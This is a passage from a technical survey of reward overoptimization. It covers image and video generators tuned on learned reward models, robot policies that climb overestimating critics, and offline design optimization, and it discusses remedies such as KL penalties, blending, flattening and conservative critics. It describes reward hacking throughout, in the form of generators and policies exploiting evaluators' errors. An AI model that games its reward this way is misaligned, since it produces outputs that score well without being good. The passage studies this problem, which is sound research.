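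The usual safeguard is a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the original $p_0$. The optimum then becomes

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\lambda},$$

which reweights the original generator's pictures. Moving all the probability into a region that originally had a share $q$ of it costs at least $\ln(1/q)$. If an off-manifold region has a share of $10^{-100}$, the cost is 230. Keeping only the top-scoring millionth of the generator's own pictures costs 13.8. The penalty is thus a much stronger barrier to off-manifold exploitation than to loss of variety.

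The penalty is also hard to tune in practice. Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore with DRaFT. A penalty weight of 10 gave good pictures with the larger model, SDXL, but broke the smaller one, which did best at 0.1.

Their own method leaves the tuned weights alone and blends the two generators while drawing a picture. At denoising step $t$ it uses

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{original}}+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)f_{\text{tuned}},$$

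where $\gamma$ here is a blending weight that falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The original generator therefore controls the early steps, which settle the broad layout, and the tuned one adds the detail. For a given reward, this kept more variety than the KL penalty or scaling down the weight changes, though its advantage was smaller with HPSv2 than with PickScore. In a study with 36 participants and over 1,500 votes, people preferred the blended pictures to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality. High-scoring pictures evidently exist near many different layouts, so the generator had given up far more variety than it needed to for a high score.

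When a generator collapses onto one attractive image, it exploits the evaluator while staying within the range of realistic images (on-manifold exploitation). Unlike the textbook case of adversarial noise, the image contains no hidden pattern and may deserve its score, as may the similar faces in Sorokin and colleagues' pictures. But a high average score doesn't show that the generator is good, because the evaluator scores each image separately and can't detect that they are all alike. An adversarially robust evaluator would miss the collapse for the same reason.

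### Telling the two kinds apart

Three checks on a suspicious picture are its density under the original generator, its score after that generator has cleaned it up, and its score from another evaluator. They should give roughly these results:

| Check | Off-manifold exploit | Realistic but overrated picture | Collapse onto one good picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density under the original generator | Low | Normal | Normal |
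| Score after adding and removing noise | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Score from another evaluator | Usually falls | Falls if the error isn't shared | Stays high |

Density is an unreliable measure of realism in high dimensions. Tang and colleagues point out that the all-zero vector has the highest density of any Gaussian noise vector, yet a sampler almost never draws anything near it. An unnatural output could likewise have a high density. A picture with normal density could also still exploit a model's errors, since the errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres lay where the data were as dense as anywhere else.

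Cleaning up a picture means adding some noise to it, letting the original generator remove the noise, and scoring the result. If the gain in score disappears, it probably depended on detail outside the range of realistic images. The letters experiment is encouraging because the nearest realistic image was almost always the one the attack had started from. But the result depends on the amount of noise, since too little may leave the exploit intact and too much redraws the picture, which can also erase a genuine improvement in fine texture.

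A second evaluator can detect errors on or off the manifold, but only those it doesn't share with the first. It can also make errors of its own. Dombrowski and colleagues used simple classifiers as judges, and the one for chest X-rays was only 70% accurate on ordinary test images.

All these checks look at one picture at a time, but detecting collapse requires comparing sets of pictures. Jena and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 40 prompts and measured recall, the share of the original generator's range that the tuned one still covers. Recall also falls when training removes only the original generator's bad pictures, so someone still has to judge whether the missing pictures were worth keeping.

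## What happens when image generators are trained on reward gradients?

Most experiments on this question train a generator to maximize one evaluator's score, then check the images with a reference evaluator. The most detailed early results come from Clark and colleagues, who applied DRaFT to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023.

### Large gains on the trained score, smaller gains elsewhere

Clark and colleagues trained the generator to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. Each run took 2,000 steps, with four images per step. They saw early improvement followed by collapse.

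Unlike the LAION predictor, HPSv2 takes the prompt as input. Clark and colleagues trained against it for 10,000 steps, with 16 images per step, then measured HPSv2 scores on test prompts for their own generators and seven others.

| Generator | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Weakest of the seven other generators | 0.2355 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 0.2695 |
| Strongest of the seven other generators | 0.2786 |
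| DRaFT trained on PickScore | 0.2870 |
| DRaFT trained on HPSv2, with prompts from PickScore's dataset | 0.3349 |
| DRaFT trained on HPSv2 | 0.3536 |

Training on HPSv2 with DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, almost twice the gap between the weakest and strongest of the other generators. Training on PickScore raised it by only about a fifth as much. Part of this difference probably reflects different preferences, since HPSv2 favours colourful and less photorealistic pictures, and part is probably error specific to HPSv2. These scores don't show how much each contributes. The model trained on PickScore still scored higher than all the generators not trained with DRaFT, so some of its gain is likely real, unless it comes from a flaw that both evaluators inherited from OpenCLIP-H.

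The choice of training prompts mattered much less. With prompts from a different dataset, the generator kept 78% of the gain, so it had learned changes that raise the score for almost any prompt. These changes resemble the universal patterns that fool a classifier on most photographs.

Some of these changes were useful. After longer training on a weighted mix of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score, the generator almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when prompted for one, up from less than half the time before training. But it had also learned to add detail everywhere, even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

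Strange textures can appear even without a learned evaluator. Clark and colleagues also rewarded the generator for pictures that JPEG compression reproduces badly, which can be calculated exactly. Too much of this training filled the pictures with fine texture at the expense of their content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Unnatural fine detail is weak evidence that a generator has found adversarial examples, because a badly chosen reward can also produce it.

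### What slows the collapse

Clark and colleagues tried to preserve variety by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor, a technique called dropout. The generator collapsed even with 95% switched off, as Jena and colleagues' proof implies. Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding differences between the pictures in a batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures look overly stylized.

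They had more success with limiting how far the generator moved. They trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as the reference evaluator, and compared three methods:

- **Scaling back** multiplies the learned weight changes by a constant below 1 after training.
- **Early stopping** uses a checkpoint from earlier in the run.
- **A KL penalty** adds a cost during training when the tuned generator's noise predictions differ from the original's.

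Scaling back worked best, and Clark and colleagues used a factor of 0.75 for their showcase pictures. In the toy evaluator, scaling back and early stopping would be equivalent, because training moves in a straight line and shortening the change gives an earlier checkpoint. Their different results in practice suggest that real training follows a curved path. The comparison also put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because they computed it only at the last denoising step and so did not directly penalize changes to the earlier steps, which settle a picture's layout.

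AlignProp instead varies the number of denoising steps it backpropagates through. To avoid the collapse they saw with full backpropagation, Prabhudesai and colleagues drew this number, $K$, at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The denoising step $k$ places from the end then receives a gradient with probability of about $1-k/50$, which is close to 1 for the final steps and close to 0 for the first.

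When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the learned weight changes for part of the denoising chain, they too found that early steps mostly determine what a picture shows, while later ones determine fine detail. Random truncation probably helps because it weakens the pressure on content and layout, where collapse does the most damage.

After 100 epochs of training on HPSv2, the version with randomized $K$ reached an average reward of 3.30, compared with 2.91 for $K=1$, 3.14 for $K=10$, and about 2.8 for the untuned generator, so its benefit didn't come from weaker optimization overall. Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode over long chains and did best with small fixed values of $K$, so some of the fast collapse may come from unstable training rather than from errors in the evaluator.

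In paired comparisons with 500 responses per question, people also preferred the quality of pictures from AlignProp's HPSv2-trained generator to those from the untuned generator 79.2% of the time, and found them a better match for the prompt 65.6% of the time. A generator can evidently gain a lot of reward before overoptimization begins. Prabhudesai and colleagues still list overoptimization of imperfect rewards as an unsolved problem for their method.

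### Larger image generators

Using a larger generator does not prevent the loss of variety. Sorokin and colleagues ran ReFL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the larger SDXL, with HPSv2.1 and PickScore as rewards in separate runs. They measured variety as the average distance between the features of images generated for the same prompt. After training on HPSv2.1, this distance was 0.153 for SDXL and 0.172 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. After training on PickScore, it was 0.122 for SDXL and 0.179 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

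The ImageReFL paper also offers some of the best evidence of overoptimization from human judgments. It compares ReFL with its own method, ImageReFL, which adds noise to real photographs and trains the generator to raise the reward as it removes that noise. To generate new images with SDXL, ImageReFL uses the original generator for the first 35 of 40 steps and the tuned one for only the last five. Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes across all the comparisons.

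| Generator and reward | Reward after ReFL | Reward after ImageReFL | ImageReFL's win rate for attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 37.80 | 37.00 | 45.9% |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 23.55 | 23.54 | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 39.31 | 37.00 | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 24.71 | 24.60 | 68.8% |

With SDXL and HPSv2.1, ReFL scored 2.3 points higher, but people found its pictures less attractive. PickScore and ImageReward also scored them lower, so the last part of ReFL's gain did not reflect more attractive pictures. In the two PickScore runs, the trained scores were nearly equal even though people strongly preferred one set of pictures, so by then the reward was a poor predictor of which pictures people would like. The first row is an exception, so not every high score should be treated as hacked.

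Because ImageReFL changes both the training and how images are generated, we can't tell from the votes what kind of error ReFL had exploited. But ReFL's images also became much more varied without retraining when the original generator handled just the early steps. With SDXL and HPSv2.1, the variety measure rose from 0.153 to 0.232, which fits the results of Jena and colleagues' blending method.

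Kim and Sim trained four generators with ReFL, and the largest ones changed very little, probably because their training had not gone far enough to show much hacking. On DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, HPSv2.1 rose by 7.1 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by only 2.0 for SDXL, 0.7 for Stable Diffusion 3, and 0.4 for FLUX.1-dev, another large recent generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 80,000 images, while the larger generators trained on 8,000 each with half the learning rate. Sorokin and colleagues trained SDXL for longer and reached 39.31 on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, compared with 31.21 in Kim and Sim's run.

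Researchers were still proposing new remedies in 2025 and 2026. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which used FLUX.1-dev, argues that optimizing only a few late denoising steps makes generators more prone to reward hacking. This claim is hard to reconcile with AlignProp's collapse under full backpropagation, unless the collapse came mainly from unstable gradients. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) lists DRaFT among the methods that still suffer from reward hacking.

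### Video generators

A video contains many frames, so its evaluator takes in even more numbers than an image evaluator. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trained a video generator on several rewards and compared its quality with the untuned version's as training progressed. With PickScore, quality fell far below the untuned version's early in training. With VideoAlign, a reward model made for video, quality improved at first and then gradually declined.

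PickScore was trained on still images and has no information about motion, so its early failure may come from measuring the wrong thing. VideoAlign's rise and decline fit overoptimization better.

The paper's own method stayed above the untuned generator throughout. It takes its feedback from a general vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, and leaves that model's weights unchanged. The paper suggests that fine-tuning such a model to output one number damages its general understanding of video and makes it rely on superficial cues, which would fit the account of fragile features. But the method also gives feedback on several aspects of the video, and a version with a single score was as unstable as the others, so the variety of the feedback may matter more than the frozen weights.

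*CoRe* (2026) proposes reward models that evolve together with the video generator. Like a critic, such a reward model could learn from the outputs that exploit it.

### Do sharper rewards go with worse pictures?

None of these experiments directly tests whether the exploited errors resemble adversarial examples. Kim and Sim attempted this by measuring how easily a small change to a generated picture lowers its reward. They define the sharpness of a reward model $r$ as

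$$S_1=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a picture, $\epsilon$ is a change to it, and $\rho$ is the largest length allowed for that change. A reward is sharp if some nearby picture scores much lower. Finding the true minimum would be expensive, so they take a single step of length $\rho$ against the input gradient $g=\nabla_x r(x)$:

$$S_1\approx\mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x)-r\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)\right].$$

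For small $\rho$, the drop is about $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so sharpness is essentially the average length of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this average length predicts vulnerability to small attacks.

Kim and Sim used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 reward, and tracked the reward's sharpness along with the images' PickScore and ImageReward ratings. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images tended to get lower ratings where the reward was sharper, as the adversarial account predicts.

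The correlation is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because all the measurements come from one training run. If sharpness tends to rise during training and PickScore tends to fall, the two will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. The number of training steps might correlate with PickScore just as well. The direction of cause is also unclear. Training might push the generator toward steep regions because they offer quick gains, or the generator might drift away from ordinary pictures for another reason and reach regions where the gradients are steeper. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw larger gradients on test images than on training images, even though no optimizer had pushed the images toward steep regions.

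The judges are also learned models that may share errors with HPSv2, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker than −0.80.

### Training on the worst score nearby

Kim and Sim then intervened on sharpness. Rather than maximize a picture's own score, they maximized the lowest score among its close neighbours:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r\big(f(z;\theta)+\delta\big)\Big].$$

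At each training step, the generator produces an image. The method moves the image a distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers its score fastest, computes the reward gradient at the altered image, and uses that gradient to update the generator. Kim and Sim call this flattening, though it doesn't change the reward model's weights.

A short calculation shows which errors it can remove. For small $\rho$, the objective is roughly $r(x)-\rho\lVert g\rVert$, which penalizes steepness. Its gradient is

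$$g-\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from one picture to the next. If the evaluator is linear, $H$ is zero and flattening has no effect. It would leave the toy evaluator's false share at 94%. Flattening can only help with slopes that change between neighbouring pictures, not with errors that point in the same direction everywhere.

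Kim and Sim combined this with a second version, close to sharpness-aware minimization, that shifts the generator's weights instead of the picture in the direction that lowers the score. They applied the combination to several training methods. The results for two of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DrawBench prompts were as follows.

| Training | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
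| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL, flattened | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares separate runs that differ only in where Kim and Sim compute the gradient. Anything that changes with time alone would change in both runs, so it can't explain the difference between them. In both pairs, the two untrained scores rose along with the trained one.

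But the results don't look like the removal of hacking. If a generator has been exploiting a reward, a remedy should raise the other scores while the trained score stays level or falls. With flattening, AlignProp's trained score rose by 4.5 points. Ordinary AlignProp had barely raised that score above the untuned generator's and had lowered PickScore by only 0.04, so there was little hacking to remove. It had raised HPSv2 by under 5%, compared with about 16% in Prabhudesai and colleagues' own AlignProp run, so flattening may mainly have helped a poorly performing run train properly. Even with flattening, AlignProp did worse than ordinary ReFL on all three scores.

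The ReFL results are easier to interpret because ordinary ReFL had already raised its reward a lot. Flattening added 8% to the gain in the trained score, 24% to the gain in PickScore and 20% to the gain in ImageReward. The extra improvement was larger on the untrained scores, as the adversarial account predicts, but it was modest.

On the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, flattening the reward over pictures alone raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score from 25.12 to 30.98, and shifting the generator's weights alone raised it to 31.56. Only the first technique directly tests sensitivity to small changes in the input. Shifting the weights also changes the picture, along directions the generator can easily produce, but the resulting gain may have another cause, because sharpness-aware minimization often helps ordinary training that involves no reward model. With DRTune, which passes gradients through a few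 evenly spaced denoising steps, either technique alone slightly lowered PickScore, from 21.91 to 21.83, and combining them only brought it back to 21.92.

The distance $\rho$ is also surprisingly small. Kim and Sim set the length of the whole change to 0.01. Spread over the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 picture, this is about 0.00001 per number, hundreds of times less than one brightness level. A reward model's gradient would have to be very jagged to change much over such a distance. With Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary training gave an HPSv2.1 score of 31.31, while $\rho$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave 31.29, 31.50 and 31.20. Only 0.01 improved on ordinary training, and Kim and Sim chose it using the same test prompts.

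Larger distances might need a different kind of smoothing. Kim and Sim suggest averaging the reward over random changes to the image. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) replaces the exact derivative with differences between the rewards of separate images, and relates these differences to the gradient of a smoothed reward. Such an estimate would ignore small-scale irregularities in the reward, but it could still push images toward a broad error, such as a preference for ever more saturation.

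Flattening also had no consistent effect on how far the generator moved. Kim and Sim measured this drift as the Fréchet Inception Distance between pictures from the tuned and original generators. Flattening cut it from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 for DRTune. If hacking came mainly from leaving the range of realistic pictures, a successful remedy should have reduced drift for both methods.

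Seventeen people compared pictures from versions of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 trained with and without flattening. They preferred the flattened version's appearance in 57% to 65% of comparisons and its match to the prompt in 57% to 68%, depending on the generator and training method. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small to be conclusive. It also didn't include AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where flattening had by far the largest effect on the scores. A better test would stop the ordinary and flattened runs at the same HPSv2.1 score and ask people which pictures they prefer, so that better optimization alone could not explain the result.

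## What happens when a robot controller climbs its own critic?

Critics in robot control regularly overestimate the policies trained to maximize their scores, sometimes enormously. Overestimation should be less of a problem here than in image generation, because an action may consist of only three to eight joint torques and the critic keeps learning during training. Much of it occurs because a critic learns partly from its own predictions, which has no counterpart in the image experiments.

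### How climbing turns random errors into overestimates

Write the learned critic as $\hat Q=Q+e$, where $Q$ is the true Q-function and $e$ is the error. A small step $\eta$ along the critic's action gradient changes the error at the policy's chosen action by about

$$\eta\,\nabla e\cdot(\nabla Q+\nabla e)=\eta\big(\nabla e\cdot\nabla Q+\lVert\nabla e\rVert^2\big).$$

If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the first term averages to zero, but the second is never negative. A critic whose estimates were right on average before the step therefore overestimates on average after it.

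Fujimoto and colleagues proved a similar result by comparing the policies produced by two small updates of the same size, one following the gradient of the learned critic and the other following the gradient of the true Q-function. The first policy has the higher value under the learned critic, but the second has the higher true value. So unless the critic underestimates the second policy on average, it must overestimate the first.

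This bias doesn't require a gradient. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value from a short list also overestimates that action's value, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to have a positive error.

Bootstrapping, which means training the critic on its own estimates, then makes the error grow, because each target includes the estimate for an action the policy has just moved to, and that estimate is probably too high. If every target gains an extra error $b$, the critic's total error $B$ settles where $B=b+\gamma B$, so

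$$B=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 1 per step grows to 100. A frozen reward model's errors can't grow this way.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect in DDPG on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted returns the policy achieved in 1,000 episodes, and found that the critic clearly overestimated the returns on both robots.

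Another experiment on Hopper varied how quickly the copy of the critic that supplies the training targets follows the critic. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged even without a slow copy, although they fluctuated more. When the policy kept climbing the critic, fast updates made the estimates diverge, so in this case bootstrapping became unstable only when a policy was exploiting the critic's errors.

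### Twin critics and smoothing

TD3 trains its critics on a target that uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, so the target can be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this safer than a target that is too high, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread those underestimates.

TD3 also includes a remedy closer to the adversarial account. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that a policy could overfit to narrow peaks in the critic, so they added random noise to the next action when computing the target. The noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 and never exceeds 0.5, pushes the critic to give similar actions similar values. Kim and Sim's flattening has a similar aim but leaves the evaluator unchanged.

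Removing one component at a time gave these average returns over ten runs:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the smaller-of-two target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

Removing the smoothing lowered the return by 1% to 28%. Removing the target that takes the smaller of two estimates lowered it by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d and 80% on Ant, so narrow peaks probably do less harm than broader overestimation. The number of torques doesn't explain which robots needed the second estimate, because HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six and only Walker2d needed it.

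Performance on HalfCheetah was even slightly better without it. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that overestimation can help by encouraging a policy to explore actions with high rewards. Overestimation can also waste effort if noise makes a poor region look promising.

### When no new data correct the critic

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy trains on a fixed dataset and never tries its own actions, so it never collects the low rewards that would correct the critic's overestimates.

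In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two DDPG agents on the same data at the same time. One agent controlled Hopper and collected the data, while the other only learned from it. The second agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable while the first agent's stayed steady. Because the algorithm and data were the same, the most likely explanation is that only the first agent got to test its own overrated actions.

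Expert data didn't help. An agent trained on a million steps from an expert quickly switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic overrated them. The dataset contained few bad actions from which the critic could have learned to rate them lower.

Their remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy near the data in three steps:

1. A generative model proposes several actions similar to those in the dataset.
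2. A second network climbs the critic but may change each action by at most a fixed amount.
3. The critic picks the proposal with the highest estimate.

In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. Its limit on how far an action can be changed resembles the limit in projected gradient descent but serves the opposite purpose, making the critic's estimate more likely to be right.

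Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic instead of restricting the policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds the following penalty, with weight $\alpha$, to the critic's usual training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term is a soft maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest estimates in each state. The second term raises the estimates of actions in the dataset. The method resembles adversarial training because it finds the actions an optimizer would choose and lowers their scores, although their true values are unknown.

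Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. A good Hopper policy earns a discounted return of a few hundred. On one dataset, the smaller of two critics' estimates was too high by 26 trillion, and the smallest of 20 critics' estimates was too high by 885,000. The estimate from conservative Q-learning (CQL) was 7.5 too low. Extra critics evidently help much less when they all learn from the same data and similar targets.

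Errors in the trillions require the feedback loop, in which the policy finds an action the critic overrates and the critic then trains on the inflated estimate. They don't look like adversarial examples for a fixed network.

Returns also depend on the range of the training data. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm whose policy climbs its critic, scored between −1.9 and 0.7 when trained on expert data for three robots, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Plain imitation scored between 107 and 126. SAC did better on all three robots when trained on data from random actions, scoring between 4.1 and 30.5. This fits the view that missing data cause the exploitation, since data from random actions include examples of what fails.

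### Accurate values can have wrong slopes

Suppose a critic's error is $e(a)=0.01\sin(1000a)$. Its estimates are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. A policy trained by gradient ascent on this critic would mostly follow the error.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, proved that the error in the policy gradient is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big\lVert\nabla_a\big(Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\big)\Big|_{a=\pi(s)}\Big\rVert,$$

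where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action and $L$ limits how quickly that action can change with the policy's weights. The size of the value error doesn't appear in the bound.

They then trained critics for a fixed, random policy on Pendulum, a simulated task with a single torque, where they could calculate the true gradient. They report that the ordinary critic "completely fails" to predict this gradient. Their method, MAGE, also trains the critic's slope, using a learned model of how actions change the environment. MAGE's gradient became steadily more accurate, and on a set of standard control tasks it learned at least as fast as the methods they compared it with.

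These results support part of the adversarial account, because they show that a critic's slope can be badly wrong even after training. But they also show that this error doesn't require many dimensions.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski found it surprising that ordinary critics still train reasonably good policies. One possible reason is that an update only has to point roughly toward higher value. If the action is a single torque, a slope ten times too steep still moves it in the right direction.

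*Distributions as Actions* (2025) describes a similar problem for policies that output a probability distribution over actions. A critic can be accurate at the sampled actions without sloping smoothly towards better ones. The paper proposes training the critic at points between the policy's current output and a promising action, which produced a more informative slope.

### Policies that can't reach the critic's maximum

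In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) found that on several tasks the policy climbed to a nearby local maximum of the critic and stayed there, although other actions had higher estimated values. If critics were full of easily reached false peaks, the policy should have had little trouble finding very high estimates.

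They created some of these tasks by letting actions affect a walking robot only if they fell inside certain regions. To escape the local maxima, they trained several policy networks in sequence. If $a^\dagger$ is the best action found so far, the next network climbs an approximation of

$$\Psi(s,a)=\max\{Q(s,a),\,Q(s,a^\dagger)\}.$$

This levels every peak lower than $Q(s,a^\dagger)$ and leaves higher ones in place. The critic then chooses among the networks' proposals.

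Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three policy networks, then removed two of them without changing the critic. Performance fell sharply, showing that a single policy couldn't find the best actions even with a nearly optimal critic. On ordinary walking tasks, where the critic's surface is simpler, one policy network was enough.

Choosing actions with higher critic estimates raised the real return. It would have lowered the return if the critic's highest peaks had been false, so the result suggests that most of the peaks were real rather than adversarial in these tasks, where the agents kept collecting new data.

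Jain and colleagues also dropped TD3's smoothing because nearby actions can have very different true values. In delicate manipulation, for example, a slightly different finger movement can make the robot drop the object. Their method did worse when they put the smoothing back. So a narrow peak in a critic is not always an error, and smoothing can remove information the policy needs.

### The gradient often beats imitation

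Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three ways to turn a finished critic into a policy:

- **Weighted imitation (AWR)** copies actions from the dataset and gives more weight to those with high estimates. It never uses the critic's gradient.
- **Penalized climbing (DDPG+BC)** follows the critic's gradient with a penalty for making the dataset's actions unlikely.
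- **Best-of-N (SfBC)** chooses among actions sampled from an imitation policy.

Across more than 15,000 runs, penalized climbing matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. On a walking task with varied, mostly poor data, penalized climbing scored 191, compared with 140 for best-of-N and 99 for weighted imitation. Best-of-N did better on a hard maze, scoring 24 against 17.

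Park and colleagues give several reasons why climbing does better than weighted imitation. Weighted imitation can only produce actions within the range of those in the dataset, while climbing can go somewhat beyond it. Weighted imitation can also overfit to a few highly rated actions that dominate the weighting.

Park and colleagues trained their critics only on actions in the dataset and finished before training the policy. This removed the feedback loop, which is probably part of the reason climbing worked for them when DDPG and SAC had failed offline. The penalty also helped, but they tuned its strength separately for each amount of data. Their results therefore show that climbing can work well with a suitable limit, but not how easy that limit is to choose.

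They also tried using the gradient after training. For each action $a$ that the policy proposed, they made one adjustment with the critic frozen:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method applied to a critic, except that it omits the sign function and uses a different target. It improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested, often by a lot. A small step up a frozen network's gradient can evidently help when the input has few dimensions and starts near the training data.

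### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robot policies, including diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies, generate an action from random noise over several steps, as an image diffusion model generates a picture. These policies often output a chunk of consecutive actions at once, so ten actions with seven numbers each would give the critic 70 numbers to score. Training them on a critic raises the same problem as in DRaFT, since the gradient has to pass back through every generation step.

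One solution is adjoint matching, which *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes as computing the critic's gradient at the finished action, carrying it back one step at a time, and training each step to match the direction it receives. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) targets a policy proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy that imitates the data. This has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum for image generators, and it similarly penalizes leaving the data. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses the method to train general-purpose robot policies with data from a fleet of robots.

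*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy's weights unchanged and uses the critic to steer each step as the policy generates an action. An earlier method, which performed poorly, computed the critic's gradient at the half-finished, noisy action, a kind of input the critic was not trained on. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the finished action with one large step and compute the gradient there. This worked better and was competitive with the best methods that train the policy.

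Critic error can't fully explain the failure at noisy actions, although the failure looks like off-manifold exploitation. Even a perfect critic gives misleading directions if the policy evaluates its slope at the wrong point. In a one-dimensional example, Zhou and colleagues used an exact formula as the critic, and the gradient at noisy actions still led to the wrong result.

In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) tested what a critic's gradient does to a competent policy. They used a one-step flow policy, which has no chain of steps to backpropagate through, on a precise simulated insertion task where it succeeded about half the time. They froze a well-trained critic, computed its gradient once, and moved the policy's weights along it by different distances. Moving the weights by 0.01% of their norm halved the success rate. The critic's gradient also did more damage than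 random directions that changed the actions by the same average amount.

An adversarial attack would produce the same pattern, but so could overshooting. The critic's gradient is largest where success depends most on the action, such as at the moment of insertion, so too large a step would be especially harmful there even if the gradient were correct. The critic's estimate after the step should help distinguish the two explanations, because it should fall along with success if the critic is accurate and rise if the critic is being exploited.

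Under ordinary training with this gradient, the policy's success rate fell to zero and stayed there for about half of the training budget before recovering. A penalty for departing from the demonstrations shortened the collapse but didn't prevent it. The critic in these runs hadn't been trained in advance, so some of the early damage may have come from its lack of training rather than from the subtle flaws a well-trained critic can have.

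Tang and colleagues' solution limits how much the policy's actions may change from one episode to the next, but doesn't penalize the policy for moving far from the original over many episodes. Across seven manipulation tasks, it reached an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for the best alternative. The critic can learn from new data between these small changes, which may be why the policy didn't need to stay near the demonstrations. However, the demonstrations remained in the critic's training data, and in an earlier test with neither the demonstrations nor the limit, the policy never recovered.

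*FlowDPG* (2026) trained flow policies on a critic's gradient for two real-world manipulation tasks. Training moved the policies' actions slightly further from the demonstrations and raised the critic's estimates above those for the demonstrated actions. The paper cautions that higher estimates could reflect either real improvement or exploitation of the critic's errors, and that even a small change in the actions doesn't rule out exploitation.

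## What happens when optimized designs are tested in the real world?

Checking whether a high score is real is easier in design problems than in robot control. An optimizer changes a molecule, a protein or the shape of a robot until a learned evaluator gives it a high score, and then a laboratory or a simulator measures how good the design really is. The optimizer usually changes the design instead of a policy's weights, and plain gradient ascent is then feature visualization that starts from a known design.

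### Designing from a fixed dataset

In offline model-based optimization, the optimizer has only a fixed dataset of past designs and their measured values, and it can't test new designs until it submits its final ones. It can still find a design better than any in the dataset by combining good parts, such as the front legs of one robot and the back legs of another. The simplest method fits a neural network to the data, then uses gradient ascent on the design to raise the network's predicted value.

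Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) assembled eight tasks of this kind in *Design-Bench* and compared existing methods on them. They expected plain ascent to produce designs that, like adversarial examples, fool the evaluator. Staying close to the data would prevent this but would also rule out most of the designs worth finding.

Each method's score is the true value of the best of its 128 submitted designs. This measure is forgiving because the other 127 can fail without lowering the score.

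### Lowering the scores of the evaluator's own exploits

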